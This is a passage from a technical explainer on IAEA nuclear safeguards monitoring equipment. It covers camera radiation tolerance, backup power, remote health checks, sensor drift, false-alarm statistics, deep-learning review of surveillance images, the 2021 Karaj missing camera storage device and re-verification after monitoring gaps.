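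Shielding does not change the camera's design, but it adds weight, and each extra layer helps less than the last. Gamma rays require a dense material such as lead, while neutrons require one rich in hydrogen, such as polyethylene, so a camera exposed to both kinds of radiation needs both materials. The shield must also leave an opening for the lens. *On the development of radiation tolerant surveillance camera from consumer-grade components* (2017) describes a later attempt by a Slovenian research institute and a Swedish security company, which combined shielding with ordinary parts and tested against gamma rays.

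Redesigning the system to tolerate upsets can add little weight or cost to each unit. One method is to store three copies of each important value and use the value that at least two copies share. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption before the next check, and the copies fail independently, the chance that two or more are wrong is about 3 in a million. Storing extra copies does not protect against accumulated gamma dose, which damages the circuits that hold all three.

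The investigation and repairs cost the US Support Programme over $500,000, or roughly $2,500 for each of the 200 or so digital units installed by then. This was on top of its funding for independent testing. Wyle's tests made up less than a tenth of the overall expense. From 1999 to 2001, the IAEA was spending about $2.5 million a year on new digital surveillance equipment. Earlier tests would have avoided failures at working sites and the retrofitting of installed cameras, but they would not have saved the whole $500,000 because the design would still have needed fixing.

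### What later designs changed

By January 2002 the IAEA and Euratom had a second version of their test criteria. Richter lists radiation testing by the Atominstitut in Vienna as part of the qualification stage that followed. In a separate stage, outside experts look for security weaknesses in the hardware and firmware.

Agreeing on methods for the radiation tests took longer. Fuss, Köble and colleagues (2006) produced a first version, with templates for recording the results, in *Nuclear radiation test procedures for IAEA safeguards systems*. Almost seven years after the neutron test on the DCM-14, Metzger, Köble and colleagues (2007) reported in *Test procedures for the qualification of safeguards systems* that the two agencies had until then lacked agreed procedures and criteria. They sorted equipment by radiation level into standard, high and special application classes. Their procedures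 also include control of parts to ensure that every unit delivered meets the requirement, because a manufacturer can change the chips inside a product after the test sample has passed.

Metzger and colleagues argue that protecting equipment against radiation adds almost no cost or delay if designers consider it when they first choose components. The developers of the Next Generation Surveillance System, the DCM-14's successor, took this approach. The project began in March 2005 with German and American support and aimed to build a system that could tolerate medium and high radiation levels. Its first phase included irradiation tests of crucial components.

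For its new electronic seal, the IAEA similarly asked for majority voting between stored values and for a watchdog, a timer that restarts the processor if the program stops responding. The designers of a radiation analyser chose memory chips that resist neutron upsets and added software to detect and correct errors. Richter notes that such measures become more necessary as circuits shrink, because smaller circuits are more sensitive to neutrons.

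Radiation remained a problem with the newer cameras. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, a plan of development work for which the agency seeks outside support, lists radiation damage to surveillance equipment among the expected difficulties. An American project modelled radiation effects on the new system, tested components in representative radiation and designed a neutron shield for the cameras' SD memory cards. The IAEA expected about 250 of these shields in early 2022, enough for fewer than one in five of its cameras if each takes one. A German-funded engineer was also to study radiation effects on the cards.

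Neither the IAEA nor its partners appear to have published the neutron flux or gamma dose at which the newer cameras fail. The shields suggest that the cards were a weak point, but without those figures outsiders cannot tell how much better the newer cameras withstand radiation than the DCM-14.

### Measuring the site first

Wyle received the expected site conditions by telephone, without a supporting document. The IAEA had assessed those conditions only after installing the cameras. Testing this late can reveal faults, but engineers then have to fix them within the existing design.

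It is better to measure conditions at the site first, write the measurements into the specification, test prototypes against them and only then install the equipment. The US Support Programme gave the IAEA access to instruments for such surveys as part of the response to the failures. Site measurements also show whether a test was severe enough. The 750-volt result would have been useful if somebody had recorded the spikes on a real facility's power supply.

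The reactor in Wyle's data shuts down for one month in every 18. Technicians are most likely to work inside the containment building during that month, but the neutrons come mainly from the running reactor. A survey on installation day could therefore record almost no neutrons at the spot where the camera will later fail. Dosimeters and temperature loggers would have to stay in place while the reactor runs, ideally for a full cycle. Richter puts the minimum time to develop and approve a new safeguards camera at four to five years, so an 18-month survey could fit into that time.

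Equipment also moves after approval, and technicians modify it. Pepper and colleagues recommend a new design review after every modification and a record of how each unit is configured. A technician in Vienna who had that record and measurements from the site could see that a camera has no neutron protection before sending it to a containment building.

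## Remote health checks, maintenance and backup power

Before an unattended monitoring system leaves Vienna, technicians run it on simulated signals for at least 90 days, about as long as it will later have to run unattended. According to the IAEA's 2011 handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, this catches early component failures, manufacturing defects and configuration errors while the parts are still easy to reach. Once installed, the system can still lose data because of power cuts, flat batteries, full memory cards and computer crashes. The amount lost depends on the equipment's reserves and on how soon somebody notices the fault.

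### From the mains supply to Vienna

Fixed equipment normally runs on the facility's mains supply, with a battery as backup. Portable equipment runs on batteries all the time. The handbook gives these running times without mains power:

| Equipment | Running time |
|---|---|
| Server with up to six cameras | About 48 hours |
| Radiation and video monitor for fuel on a railcar | More than a week |
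| Portable neutron detector | More than eight weeks |
| Portable single camera | Up to 100 days |
| Electronic seal | Two years |

The server and its cameras stop 48 hours after the mains fails, so a failure on Friday evening would shut them down on Sunday evening, before most people are back at work. The pictures may be useless well before then, because a power cut usually also puts out the lights in the pond hall. The IAEA developed a battery-powered LED lamp to deal with this.

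Computers that collect data from radiation detectors had a smaller reserve. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Standardization and Integration of Unattended and Remote Monitoring Systems*, the summary of a workshop in October 2002, records a draft guideline of at least three hours on battery at reduced load, to allow an orderly shutdown. Participants discussed whether the shutdown should begin when the mains failed or when the battery was nearly empty. The IAEA required the former, which protects the stored files but stops the recording. If the computer then fails to restart, a ten-minute power cut can cause an outage that lasts until the next visit, so participants suggested a watchdog to reboot it. By 2011, the standard cabinet had an uninterruptible power supply to keep the system running through short power cuts.

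The next limit is storage. A two-gigabyte card in one older digital camera held up to 150,000 pictures, depending on compression. That is enough for nearly three years at one picture every ten minutes, 104 days at one a minute, or less than two days at one a second. The 2002 guidelines called for 100 days of storage, which gives an inspector on a 90-day schedule ten days' leeway.

Memory cards can also fail, so the newer cameras make several copies of each picture. Sandia National Laboratories' *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012) describes how the Next Generation Surveillance System does this. The camera saves each picture on its own card, an interface module in a nearby cabinet copies it to a second card, and a storage unit copies it to each of two 128-gigabyte drives, so either drive can fail without loss of data. Each unit in the cabinet has its own backup power. The camera has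 a local battery and can still record if the whole cabinet stops working. If the camera fails, the copies preserve only the pictures already taken.

Data travels from the facility to Vienna or a regional office through an encrypted tunnel over a telephone line, a broadband connection or a satellite link. When a broken link is restored, the equipment has to send the backlog. The older card's capacity implies about 13 kilobytes a picture, so 90 days of pictures at ten-minute intervals come to 173 megabytes. Sending them would take about seven hours over a dial-up modem and a little over two minutes over a 10-megabit connection.

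A computer failure at headquarters doesn't stop recording in the field, but it delays review and keeps staff from seeing new faults. In 2025, the IAEA reported that it had practised restoring its systems at a disaster recovery site in Seibersdorf and had completed a backup site for its Tokyo office.

### Polling sensors directly

Radiation sensors traditionally sent their readings to one collection computer in the facility, which stored them for the inspector. By 2002, Microsoft no longer supported these computers' operating system, Windows NT, and the IAEA could no longer get drives for one of the removable disks it used. A survey found that inspectors struggled with Windows error messages and the removable disks. The workshop concluded that the IAEA should look at designs without a central computer.

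By 2019, the IAEA was collecting data directly from cameras and sensors where it could. In direct polling, a server contacts each device on a schedule and retrieves the data stored since the last contact. The change is incomplete. In 2025, the agency still listed collection computers among the devices it polls and said that it polls directly "to the extent possible".

Suppose a CANDU plant has 20 sensors that each work 99.5 per cent of the time, and a collection computer that works 99 per cent of the time. If the sensors have no memory of their own, the IAEA gets usable data from each one 98.5 per cent of the time and loses data from all 20 at once for three or four days a year. With direct polling, each sensor provides usable data 99.5 per cent of the time. The sensors also mostly fail one at a time, so a neighbouring sensor may cover the gap.

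If sensors are polled directly, each one needs its own memory and clock and has to authenticate its own data. In 2002, participants were still debating whether each sensor should have a data buffer. Without a buffer, a sensor loses its readings whenever the network goes down, so direct polling would replace one common point of failure with another.

### What state-of-health data reveal

State-of-health data are a device's readings of its own condition, such as its battery voltage, temperature and free storage. In 2011, the IAEA said that computers in Vienna collected these data every night and displayed the results on large screens. Technicians could look up a device's history, including earlier repairs. A nightly check suits a 48-hour battery reasonably well, because even if the mains fails just after one check, the battery has about 24 hours of power left at the next.

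Voltage readings can miss a failing battery. The electronic seal uses two lithium cells, which tend to hold a nearly constant voltage until they are almost empty, so technicians also need to know when the cells were last replaced. The lead-acid batteries common in backup supplies can lose half their capacity and still show a normal voltage while the mains is charging them. A 48-hour reserve would then last only 24 hours. The surest way to detect this loss is to disconnect the mains and time how long the battery runs.

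Free storage is easier to interpret, because technicians can divide the remaining space by the daily use. The older card holds about 520 days of pictures taken every five minutes. If a flickering lamp triggers an extra picture every ten seconds, the card will fill in 17 days. Technicians would see the faster use in the nightly figures within a day or two, in time for somebody to change the trigger setting or the lamp.

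To detect a wrong clock, the server compares the device's time with its own. An ordinary quartz clock might gain or lose 20 parts per million, or about two and a half minutes over 90 days. That hardly matters for a single camera, but it can make a seal seem to open before the camera shows the person reaching it. If the server has logged the error every night, reviewers can correct the times. A sudden jump of months or years suggests that the clock has reset.

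A dead radiation channel usually reads zero, which reveals the fault because a working detector always picks up some background. A channel can also freeze at a plausible value. Radioactive decay is random, so a detector that averages 100 counts a minute should vary by about 10 from one minute to the next. If it records exactly 100 every minute, the electronics are probably repeating an old reading.

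All these checks need thresholds, and with so many devices, false alerts are a practical problem. At the end of 2019, the IAEA was receiving 1,708 data streams from 140 facilities: 775 from surveillance systems, 559 from electronic seals and 374 from unattended monitoring systems. If each stream produced one false alert every 500 nights, headquarters would get about 1,250 a year. The agency could not send a technician for every one, so staff have to judge which to investigate remotely first.

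*Four Years Of Experience On State Of Health (SoH) Remote Data Transmission* (Moreira, Bonino and colleagues, 2021) describes daily health reports from two reactors, Angra 2 in Brazil and Atucha 2 in Argentina. The reports cover three cameras and an interface module at each plant. Atucha 2 refuels while running, so its reports also cover a monitor that counts spent fuel. The IAEA and ABACC, the two countries' joint safeguards agency, review the reports independently, so one may catch a fault that the other misses.

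The abstract by Moreira and colleagues gives no count of failures or of gaps avoided. Even a full count would be small, because at the rate in the 1990s field test, one failure in 170 months of camera operation, six cameras would have had fewer than two failures in four years. The IAEA's handbook says that remote health reports can "in principle" make a system significantly more reliable than servicing it at fixed intervals does. The reasoning is sound, but measuring the effect would require comparing outage lengths at connected and unconnected sites, and the IAEA does not appear to have published such a comparison.

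### Sensor drift

Health reports are much less useful for detecting drift, because a drifting sensor still has power, free storage and a working link. In the continuous enrichment monitor, an older device for gas centrifuge plants, several kinds of drift can affect one result. The handbook describes how the monitor works but gives no drift rates, so the amounts of drift given below are based on the general properties of its parts.

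The monitor checks that the uranium gas in a pipe is low-enriched. A sodium iodide detector counts gamma rays from uranium-235 at an energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV). A cadmium-109 source sends X-rays through the pipe, and the more gas there is, the fewer get through. In simplified form:

enrichment ∝ gamma rays from uranium-235 ÷ amount of gas

The cadmium source has a half-life of about 462 days, so it weakens by 13 per cent over 90 days. Software can correct for this predictable decay, but the correction depends on the date. If the monitor's clock is a week behind, the software overestimates the source's strength by 1 per cent and treats the missing X-rays as absorbed by extra gas. If the gas normally absorbs a fifth of the X-rays, the monitor overestimates the amount of gas by about 4.5 per cent and reports uranium enriched to 5.0 per cent as 4.8 per cent.

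The gamma detector's sodium iodide crystal gives off a flash of light for each gamma ray, and the flash gets about 0.3 per cent dimmer for each degree of warming. If the pipe hall warms by 10°C, the 186 keV gamma rays appear at about 180 keV. A detector of typical resolution that counts everything between 166 and 206 keV would then miss about 3 per cent of them, and a reading of 5.0 would fall to about 4.9. Ageing has a similar effect over months or years, as the light sensor weakens and the crystal absorbs moisture. Software can correct for both by finding the peak in each spectrum and moving the counting range to match.

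A changing background can push the result the other way. Uranium gas leaves deposits on the inside of the pipe, and these emit the same gamma rays as the gas. The monitor can separate the two when operators change the pressure, because only the gas signal falls with pressure. Suppose the detector records 1,000 counts at normal pressure and 525 at half pressure. Halving the gas removed 475 counts, so the gas accounts for 950 counts at normal pressure and the deposit for 50. Without this check, the monitor would report an enrichment of 5.0 per cent for gas that is really at 4.75 per cent.

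These errors can partly cancel, so a plausible result does not prove that the instrument is working properly. The newer online enrichment monitor, which Fournier describes, has no decaying X-ray source to correct for, but drift in its pressure sensor has a similar effect.

Many neutron detectors use tubes of helium-3 gas, which produce an electrical pulse for each neutron they capture, and the electronics count every pulse above a threshold. As the tube or its amplifier ages, the pulses shrink, but the count barely changes at first because most pulses are still well above the threshold. It can then drop quickly. Technicians can spot the problem earlier if the system records the size of the pulses as well as their number. Neutron background also changes when the operator moves other material nearby. A cask of spent fuel parked beside a detector raises its count even though nothing has passed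 through the route it monitors.

Comparing two detectors that measure the same material can reveal drift. The IAEA fits some dry-storage silos with a pair of silicon detectors at different heights, mainly to show which way the fuel is moving. The ratio of their counts should stay the same from one identical load to the next. If each detector records 10,000 counts, random variation in the ratio is about 1.4 per cent, so a 5 per cent change stands out. If one detector loses 1 per cent of its sensitivity a day, daily comparisons would reveal the loss in about five days, long before a bundle counter starts to miss bundles. However, two detectors of the same type in the same heat may age at the same rate, which would leave the ratio unchanged.

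A reference source avoids that weakness because its strength does not depend on the detector. An inspector places a small sealed source at a fixed distance and compares the count with the one from installation. The inspector must correct for the source's decay. Californium-252, a common neutron source, weakens by about 6 per cent in 90 days. If the inspector runs this check only during visits, a failed check leaves the whole period since the previous visit in doubt. A source built into the instrument allows daily checks, but it adds to the background in every measurement.

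Background radiation can also serve as a reference. At CANDU reactors, the monitor that detects fuel leaving the core also picks up a steady signal proportional to the reactor's power. If the signal at full power is 10 per cent lower in March than in January, the detector has probably lost sensitivity. This check is free and runs continuously. But if the operator supplies the power figure, the IAEA is partly relying on the party it is inspecting, so it still needs to test the detector occasionally with its own radiation source.

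### Maintenance, spares and repair visits

The IAEA reported that installing, maintaining and supporting equipment in the field took 1,133 days of work in 2019, up from 1,003.5 in 2018. The 2019 total excludes travel and rest days and is equivalent to about three people working on site every day of the year. The agency also dispatched about 7,000 pieces of equipment for field work. About 2,900 went by cargo, and inspectors and technicians carried the other 4,100 by hand.

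The IAEA does not say how much of this time was spent on repairs. At the failure rate in the 1990s field test, its 1,425 cameras would have had about 100 failures in 2019. If each took two days on site to fix, repairs would have taken about 200 days, less than a fifth of the total. Much of the rest was probably spent on installation, since the agency added 150 of the newer cameras that year.

Preventive maintenance means replacing or servicing parts before they fail. It works for parts that wear out, such as batteries, fans, lamps and hard drives, but not for parts with a constant failure rate, because an old one is no more likely to fail next month than a new one. Early replacement can even cause failures, since the new part may have a manufacturing defect or the technician may connect it wrongly.

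Replacing or recharging batteries alone requires regular work. If all 559 electronic seals that transmitted data in 2019 ran on two-year batteries, the IAEA would need to service about 280 a year. For long installations, it can supply the seals with external power instead. Technicians usually swap the portable neutron detector for a fully charged unit, which keeps the visit short.

The newer cameras also keep their sensitive parts inside a sealed core, so outside technicians can quickly replace other modules without putting the authenticity of the data at risk. The handbook reports that technicians can often correct faults in remotely monitored systems from their desks, presumably by restarting a device or changing its settings. The IAEA also uses the data link to take inventory of connected equipment, which used to take up inspectors' time on site.

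The agency needs fewer spares if its equipment is standardized. Suppose a regional office looks after 150 identical cameras with the field test's failure rate and restocks every three months. It should expect between two and three failures in that time, and six spares would be enough in 98 per cent of cases. If the cameras were split equally among three incompatible types, the office would need nine spares, three of each type, to have enough in 96 per cent of cases.

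In 2002, the IAEA had a list of standard components in eight categories, because it could afford only a limited stock of spares. However, there is a risk that manufacturers will stop making standard parts. Some workshop participants pointed out that manufacturers often supported equipment for only five to seven years, while the draft guidelines called for testing equivalent to ten years of use. The agency had already bought a reserve of critical components in case they became unavailable.

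### What remote checks miss

A camera can pass every health check with a crate in front of its lens. The battery is charged, the clock is right, and the pictures arrive on time with valid authentication codes. Software at headquarters checks for missing or black pictures, so it does not flag a well-lit picture of a crate. Software that detects changes in the scene may register the crate's arrival, but in a busy hall this is one change among many. After that, the picture stays the same and the software detects no further change.

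A camera that somebody has knocked out of position is similar, and so is one with a dirty lens, although its pictures get worse too gradually to trigger a scene-change alert. A radiation detector that has come loose and moved a few centimetres from the pipe is the equivalent for radiation sensors. It still records background and its readings vary normally, but it counts fewer of the gamma rays it is meant to measure.

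The simplest way to detect a blocked camera is for a person to look at a recent picture. At ten seconds each, a daily check of all 775 surveillance streams of 2019 would take one person a little over two hours. Software could shorten this by comparing each picture with a reference image from the day of installation and showing staff only the ones that differ. Both methods require the site to send pictures to headquarters. If it transmits only state-of-health data, nobody will discover the blockage until an inspector collects the pictures.

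A second camera with a different view protects the record in the meantime. PNNL, a US national laboratory, recommends at least two cameras where enrichment plants feed in and withdraw uranium, in case one fails, is blocked or gets knocked out of position. The cameras should be far enough apart that one crate cannot block both.

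## Telling a fault from tampering

A crate in front of a lens may have been left there carelessly or placed there to block the view, and the pictures look the same either way. Safeguards equipment has tamper indications to help distinguish the two, but they detect only physical events, such as an interrupted light signal or an opened lid. Staff must then compare the alert with other evidence to judge whether somebody meant to interfere.

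### What tamper indications register

The electronic seal checks its fibre loop about eight times a second, according to the IAEA's 2011 handbook. Microswitches detect when the housing is opened, and a layer of fine wire inside it detects drilling. If somebody opens the housing, the seal erases the keys that authenticate its data and becomes unusable. A separate battery, which lasts about ten years, powers this.

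Signs of tampering with a seal can have innocent causes. A trolley can crush the fibre and permanently open the loop. A loose connector near a pump can vibrate and briefly interrupt the light, again and again. A fitter may open the hatch for maintenance a day earlier than the operator declared. If the main batteries run down, the seal stops checking its loop, leaving a gap in the log that could hide an opening. A faulty microswitch can erase the keys just as a real intrusion would.

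In the newer cameras, an electronic seal protects the core module. A picture's authentication code can fail to match because somebody altered the picture, or because a memory card or data transfer corrupted the file. Scene-change detection registers when somebody turns a camera, but also when vibration makes it slip on its bracket.

Cables are harder to monitor because they run through parts of the plant where people work. Idaho National Laboratory studied a method that looks for changes in a cable's electrical noise, and tested it on three types of cable common in IAEA systems. Radio signals can also change the noise, so the laboratory used an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs radio waves, to separate their effect from the cable's own. A working plant has radios and electric motors but no such chamber, so interference there can't be separated in this way.

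### Published false-alarm rates

The IAEA does not appear to publish a false-alarm rate for any of its cameras, seals or enclosures, although several field trials could have produced one.

From October 1996 to May 1997, the IAEA and the US Department of Energy tested remote monitoring in a vault of highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They fitted two storage trays with fibre-optic seals, motion sensors, electronic tags and radiation sensors, and installed cameras. During the monthly inspections, staff deliberately opened, removed and replaced containers so the team could compare the alarms with known events. This design could have measured both missed events and false alarms, but *Technical Results of Y-12/IAEA Field Trial of Remote Monitoring System*, by Corbell, Whitaker and colleagues, gives neither count.

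The team describes changes that would have reduced unnecessary alarms. They reset the motion sensor to report the end of a movement only after the tray had been still for 60 seconds. Without that delay, a tray that rocked several times could send a separate report each time. The tag readers needed better connections and grounding, since a bad contact can make a container appear to be missing.

The trial's closest equivalent to a false-alarm rate is how often data authentication failed. The review software failed to authenticate the data from two of about 240 days. If both failures were caused by faults rather than tampering, the false-alarm rate was about 0.8 per cent a day, and about half of all 90-day inspection intervals would contain at least one false alarm. With only two cases, the true rate could be from 0.1 to 3 per cent a day.

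A later trial in Argentina tested a laser curtain, which scans an area with lasers and raises an alarm when an object enters a defined zone. In November 2019, the IAEA and ABACC set up two laser heads in a store for spent research-reactor fuel and moved cardboard boxes on sticks to imitate a fuel flask. Moreira, Bonino and colleagues (2020) report in *Laser Curtain for Containment (LCCT) advance technology* that the system registered every event but sometimes misclassified it. A black box reflects little light, and when its corners pointed at the lasers, the system logged a change in the perimeter instead of an intrusion. The two heads were also two seconds out of sync, which distorted the outline of a moving box.

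Moreira and colleagues do not say how many alarms occurred when nothing had moved. The test lasted only about two days, so even if there were none, it could not rule out a rate of 1.5 false alarms a day at 95 per cent confidence. The IAEA has since completed a field test at a German spent fuel store, and by the end of 2024 it had laser curtains at five facilities in four states. The IAEA did not give a false-alarm rate when it reported this.

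In RFID Journal's *Mitsui Completes Successful E-Seal Trial* (2005), the shipping company reports that 65 electronic cargo container seals worked without the false positives that had plagued earlier trials. This is encouraging, but no false alarms among 65 seals is consistent with a true rate of up to 4.5 per cent per seal. The seals were also a different product from IAEA equipment and served a different purpose.

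Measuring an error rate near 1 per cent takes thousands of records. *Using Laser Scanners as Smart Sensors to Detect and Categorize Entry/Exit Events* describes a suitable test at a plutonium store, in which people would classify several thousand records from two years of operation and compare their answers with the software's. With 3,000 records and an error rate of 1 per cent, the measured rate would be accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points.

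### Why most alerts are false

Even a low false-alarm rate produces mostly false alerts if tampering is rare. Suppose that somebody tampers with a device in 1 of every 10,000 inspection intervals. The device detects 95 per cent of tampering and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other intervals. These are illustrative numbers, not measurements of IAEA equipment. A million intervals would then include:

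- 100 with tampering, of which 95 produce an alert
- 999,900 without tampering, of which 9,999 produce an alert

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts, or about 0.9 per cent, mean tampering. The general formula is:

chance that an alert means tampering = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of intervals with tampering, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Perfect detection would raise the probability that an alert reflects tampering only from 0.94 to 0.99 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 8.7 per cent. It would also be 8.7 per cent if tampering were ten times as common. Two analysts can therefore agree about how well a seal works but disagree about how likely an alert is to reflect tampering, because they disagree about how likely the state is to tamper.

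On these assumptions, the 1,708 data streams that the IAEA received in 2019 would have produced about 68 false alerts a year and one true alert about every 18 months. Alarm stations for ordinary physical security have the same problem. Galiardi, Verzi and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories report that false and nuisance alarms often overwhelm the operators.

A second alert, if independent of the first, makes tampering much more likely. In the same million intervals, both devices would detect about 90 of the 100 cases of tampering (95 per cent of 95). Both would give a false alarm in about 100 of the other intervals (1 per cent of 9,999). When both devices give an alert, the cause is therefore tampering about 47 per cent of the time, and a third independent alert would raise this to 99 per cent.

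But suppose a forklift hits a wall that carries both a camera and the fibre of a seal. Both devices raise an alert, and the seal's alert adds almost nothing to the camera's because the same knock caused both. The two alerts are good evidence that something happened at that moment, but not that it was tampering. The earlier formula for common-cause failures also works for false alarms, with f in place of q and β as the share of each device's false alarms that have a cause in common with the other's. Even a small share matters a great deal, assuming that the devices still detect tampering independently:

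| Share of false alarms with a shared cause | Chance that two alerts mean tampering |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 31% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |
| Half | 1.8% |
| All | 0.9% |

The IAEA's handbook describes covering material that is difficult to reach with two functionally independent devices that have no common failure mode, such as a seal and a camera. A laser curtain also complements a camera well because it supplies its own light. Sequeira, Wolfart and colleagues (2021), in *Laser Curtain for Containment and Tracking*, expect it to be much less sensitive to changes in lighting than video. However, they also propose using existing camera mountings for the laser heads, and one knock can set off both a camera and a laser head if they share a mounting.

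### False flags in image review

Inspectors also rely on software to pick out pictures that deserve attention, and the software can flag the wrong ones. Cui, Gastelum and colleagues (2018), in *Using Deep Machine Learning to Conduct Object-Based Identification and Motion Detection*, define the two standard measures of its accuracy:

- precision = correct flags ÷ all flags
- recall = correct flags ÷ all pictures that the software should have flagged

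Precision depends on how rare the relevant pictures are. Suppose a pond camera takes 13,000 pictures in an inspection interval, of which 12 show a cask. If the software flags 11 of those 12 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it produces 141 flags and its precision is only 8 per cent. The software is still useful, because an inspector who spends ten seconds on each picture can check 141 in less than 25 minutes, while checking all 13,000 would take 36 hours. It makes sense to accept many false flags for better recall, because a missed cask could hide a removal of fuel, while a false flag takes only seconds to check.

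The older software flags changes in the scene, which works poorly in a busy hall. Cui and colleagues write that moving one cask into dry storage can take one to two weeks, with people, cranes and containers moving throughout. *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* reports that inspectors at some facilities spend several person-days reviewing a month of video. Reviewers also make mistakes when they are tired.

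Deep-learning software learns from labelled examples to recognise particular objects. It gives each possible object a confidence score and flags those above a threshold. *Safeguards Technology Development Program Annual Report of FY 2018* (Cui, 2019) describes tests at Brookhaven and Sandia that used drums and other containers in place of fuel casks. A threshold of about 0.5 balanced precision and recall. At 0.01, the software missed fewer objects but produced more false flags.

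An unfamiliar building caused much bigger errors. A Brookhaven model trained on about 425 pictures from one facility had a mean average precision of 83 per cent there, while a model trained only on pictures from elsewhere scored about 30 per cent. Adding 25 local pictures to the training set roughly doubled the lower score, and adding 100 to 150 brought it close to 83 per cent. Mean average precision combines precision across levels of recall and averages it over the types of object, so a score of 83 per cent does not mean that 17 per cent of flags are false.

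Sandia's results showed an even larger gap. A model trained on smartphone photographs and pictures from open sources scored 81 per cent at finding a container in other phone photographs, but 18 per cent on pictures from the safeguards cameras. It rarely found the cranes there, although one crane was only partly in view. A score from one building is therefore poor evidence of how the software will perform in another, and the IAEA needs to test it separately at each facility.

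Later tests used real casks. *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) reports a score of 92.9 per cent for finding spent fuel casks in 475 surveillance pictures. IAEA staff then trained models to follow casks from the ponds of CANDU plants to dry storage. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes accuracy as "far superior" to that of motion detection, but the abstract gives no numbers. The software analyses pictures as they arrive in Vienna, and inspectors decide what each flagged event means.

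By mid-2025, the IAEA had authorised deep-learning review at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The agency reports that the software substantially reduces the time inspectors spend on review, but gives no rate of false flags or missed casks. It could estimate the rate of missed casks by checking whether the software flagged a cask each time the operator declared that one had moved.

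Software trained to find casks can miss other unusual events. *A Deep Learning Method For Spatio-temporal Detection Of Atypical Activity* (Smith, Hannasch and colleagues, 2021) describes work on flagging unexpected objects and activities of any kind. Such a method will probably produce more false flags, since most unusual events in a working plant are harmless. Flags from two programs that analyse the same picture are not independent, because a reflection or a shadow could cause errors in both.

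### The order of inquiry

The IAEA does not appear to publish a step-by-step procedure for investigating an alert. When an alert occurs, such as an electronic seal on a fuel pond hatch logging a four-second opening at 02:14, it makes sense to start with the evidence already in Vienna and leave travel and laboratory work until later.

Technicians would first read the seal's log and state-of-health data. If the seal's loop has opened for a few seconds every time a nearby pump started, the likely cause is a loose connector. A sharp drop in battery voltage when the loop opened would suggest an electrical fault. Technicians should also check the seal's clock before matching the opening with the camera's pictures.

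Inspectors next check the neighbouring sensors. The camera takes a picture every ten minutes, so it could easily miss someone who touched the seal for four seconds, but it would have photographed the removal of a cask about a dozen times. Pictures of an idle crane are therefore good evidence that no cask left the hall. A radiation detector on the same route can confirm this without depending on the camera or the lights.

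The newer cameras can also take a picture when a seal opens. One camera in the Y-12 trial did this, but a single frame gave inspectors little information. Corbell and colleagues planned to change the camera so it would keep a series of pictures from before, during and after an event.

After that, the IAEA can compare the alert with the operator's records. A maintenance log entry from the same night is stronger evidence than an explanation the operator writes after hearing about the alert. Under one IAEA arrangement for sharing data with national authorities, an automated system has since 2009 released monitoring data to the authority only after the operator or the authority has submitted an encrypted declaration, so they cannot adjust the declaration to fit the data. Laser curtains allow a more detailed comparison because they record the order in which a cask enters each zone, which staff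 can check against the declared route.

If the cause is still unclear, someone has to visit the site. The handbook says that inspectors must examine the container, the wire or fibre that closes it, and the seal itself, because an intact seal doesn't rule out tampering if the container has a hole in it. They should photograph everything before touching it. If the loop opens again when the operator starts the pump, that is strong evidence of a fault rather than tampering. The inspector can then fit a new seal and send the old one to Vienna.

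The IAEA's equipment laboratory checks returned items for radiation, and specialists then look for marks and try to reproduce the fault. Early tests on the DCM-14 cameras showed that failing to reproduce a fault does not mean somebody tampered with the device.

If doubt remains, the agency can treat the case as an anomaly, its formal category for an unusual condition that limits its ability to conclude that nobody diverted material. It can ask the state for an explanation and, if the answer is inadequate, report to the Board of Governors. It can also check the material itself before it knows what caused the alert.

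### The missing storage device at Karaj

In 2021, an inquiry at Karaj, near Tehran, stalled because the IAEA had no storage device to examine. An explosion that June damaged a workshop there that makes parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran called it sabotage and blamed Israel. Bloomberg's *Nuclear Monitors Say Surveillance Gear Missing in Iran* (2021) reports that Iran had suspended the IAEA's access in February but let the agency's cameras keep recording.

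Iran removed the four cameras and showed them to inspectors on 4 September. One was in pieces, and its recording unit and storage medium were not among the remains. Another was severely damaged, and two looked intact. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, wrote that the agency could not recover continuity of knowledge over the activities the cameras had recorded.

The IAEA and Iran explained the loss differently. Asked in December whether the footage could simply have vanished, Grossi said the agency had doubts and that it was "very strange that it disappears", according to Business Recorder. In Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site*, an unnamed official of Iran's atomic energy organisation says the sabotage also destroyed the storage device and criticises the IAEA for failing to prevent such attacks.

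Both accounts fit the public evidence. The explosion could have destroyed the camera's memory, or somebody could have taken the memory from the wreckage. The absence of any memory fragments counts somewhat against the Iranian account, since other parts of the same camera survived. How much it counts depends on how carefully anyone searched the debris, and Iran had moved the cameras before inspectors saw them. The explosion could account for both the wrecked camera and the missing memory, so they are not independent signs of tampering by Iran.

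In December 2021, Iran agreed to let the IAEA reinstall cameras at Karaj, with the footage to remain under seal in Iran, but the agreement did not cover the missing device. The IAEA (2026) told its Board of Governors in June 2026 that it had stopped all in-field verification in Iran that February, so inspectors are even less likely to find out what happened to the device.

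## Re-verifying nuclear material after a monitoring gap

Re-verification means counting or measuring nuclear material again because the IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge. If inspectors find every fuel assembly still in the pond, it matters much less whether a blown fuse or sabotage disabled the camera. Re-verification can take a few days at an open pond but may be impractical for fuel in a welded cask, so the agency first tries to show that it isn't necessary.

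### From the last good picture to a closed case

The IAEA does not appear to publish its full procedure, but the main steps can be inferred from what inspectors have to establish. Suppose a camera overlooks a pond containing 6,375 spent fuel assemblies from boiling-water reactors. The camera takes its last usable picture on 3 March, and a technician gets it working again on 21 March.

Inspectors first determine how long the gap lasted, counting from the last picture they can trust to the first one after the repair. The last message to reach Vienna doesn't reliably show when the gap began, because the data link may have failed before or after the camera did. If a metal seal is broken, the gap starts at the inspector's previous visit.

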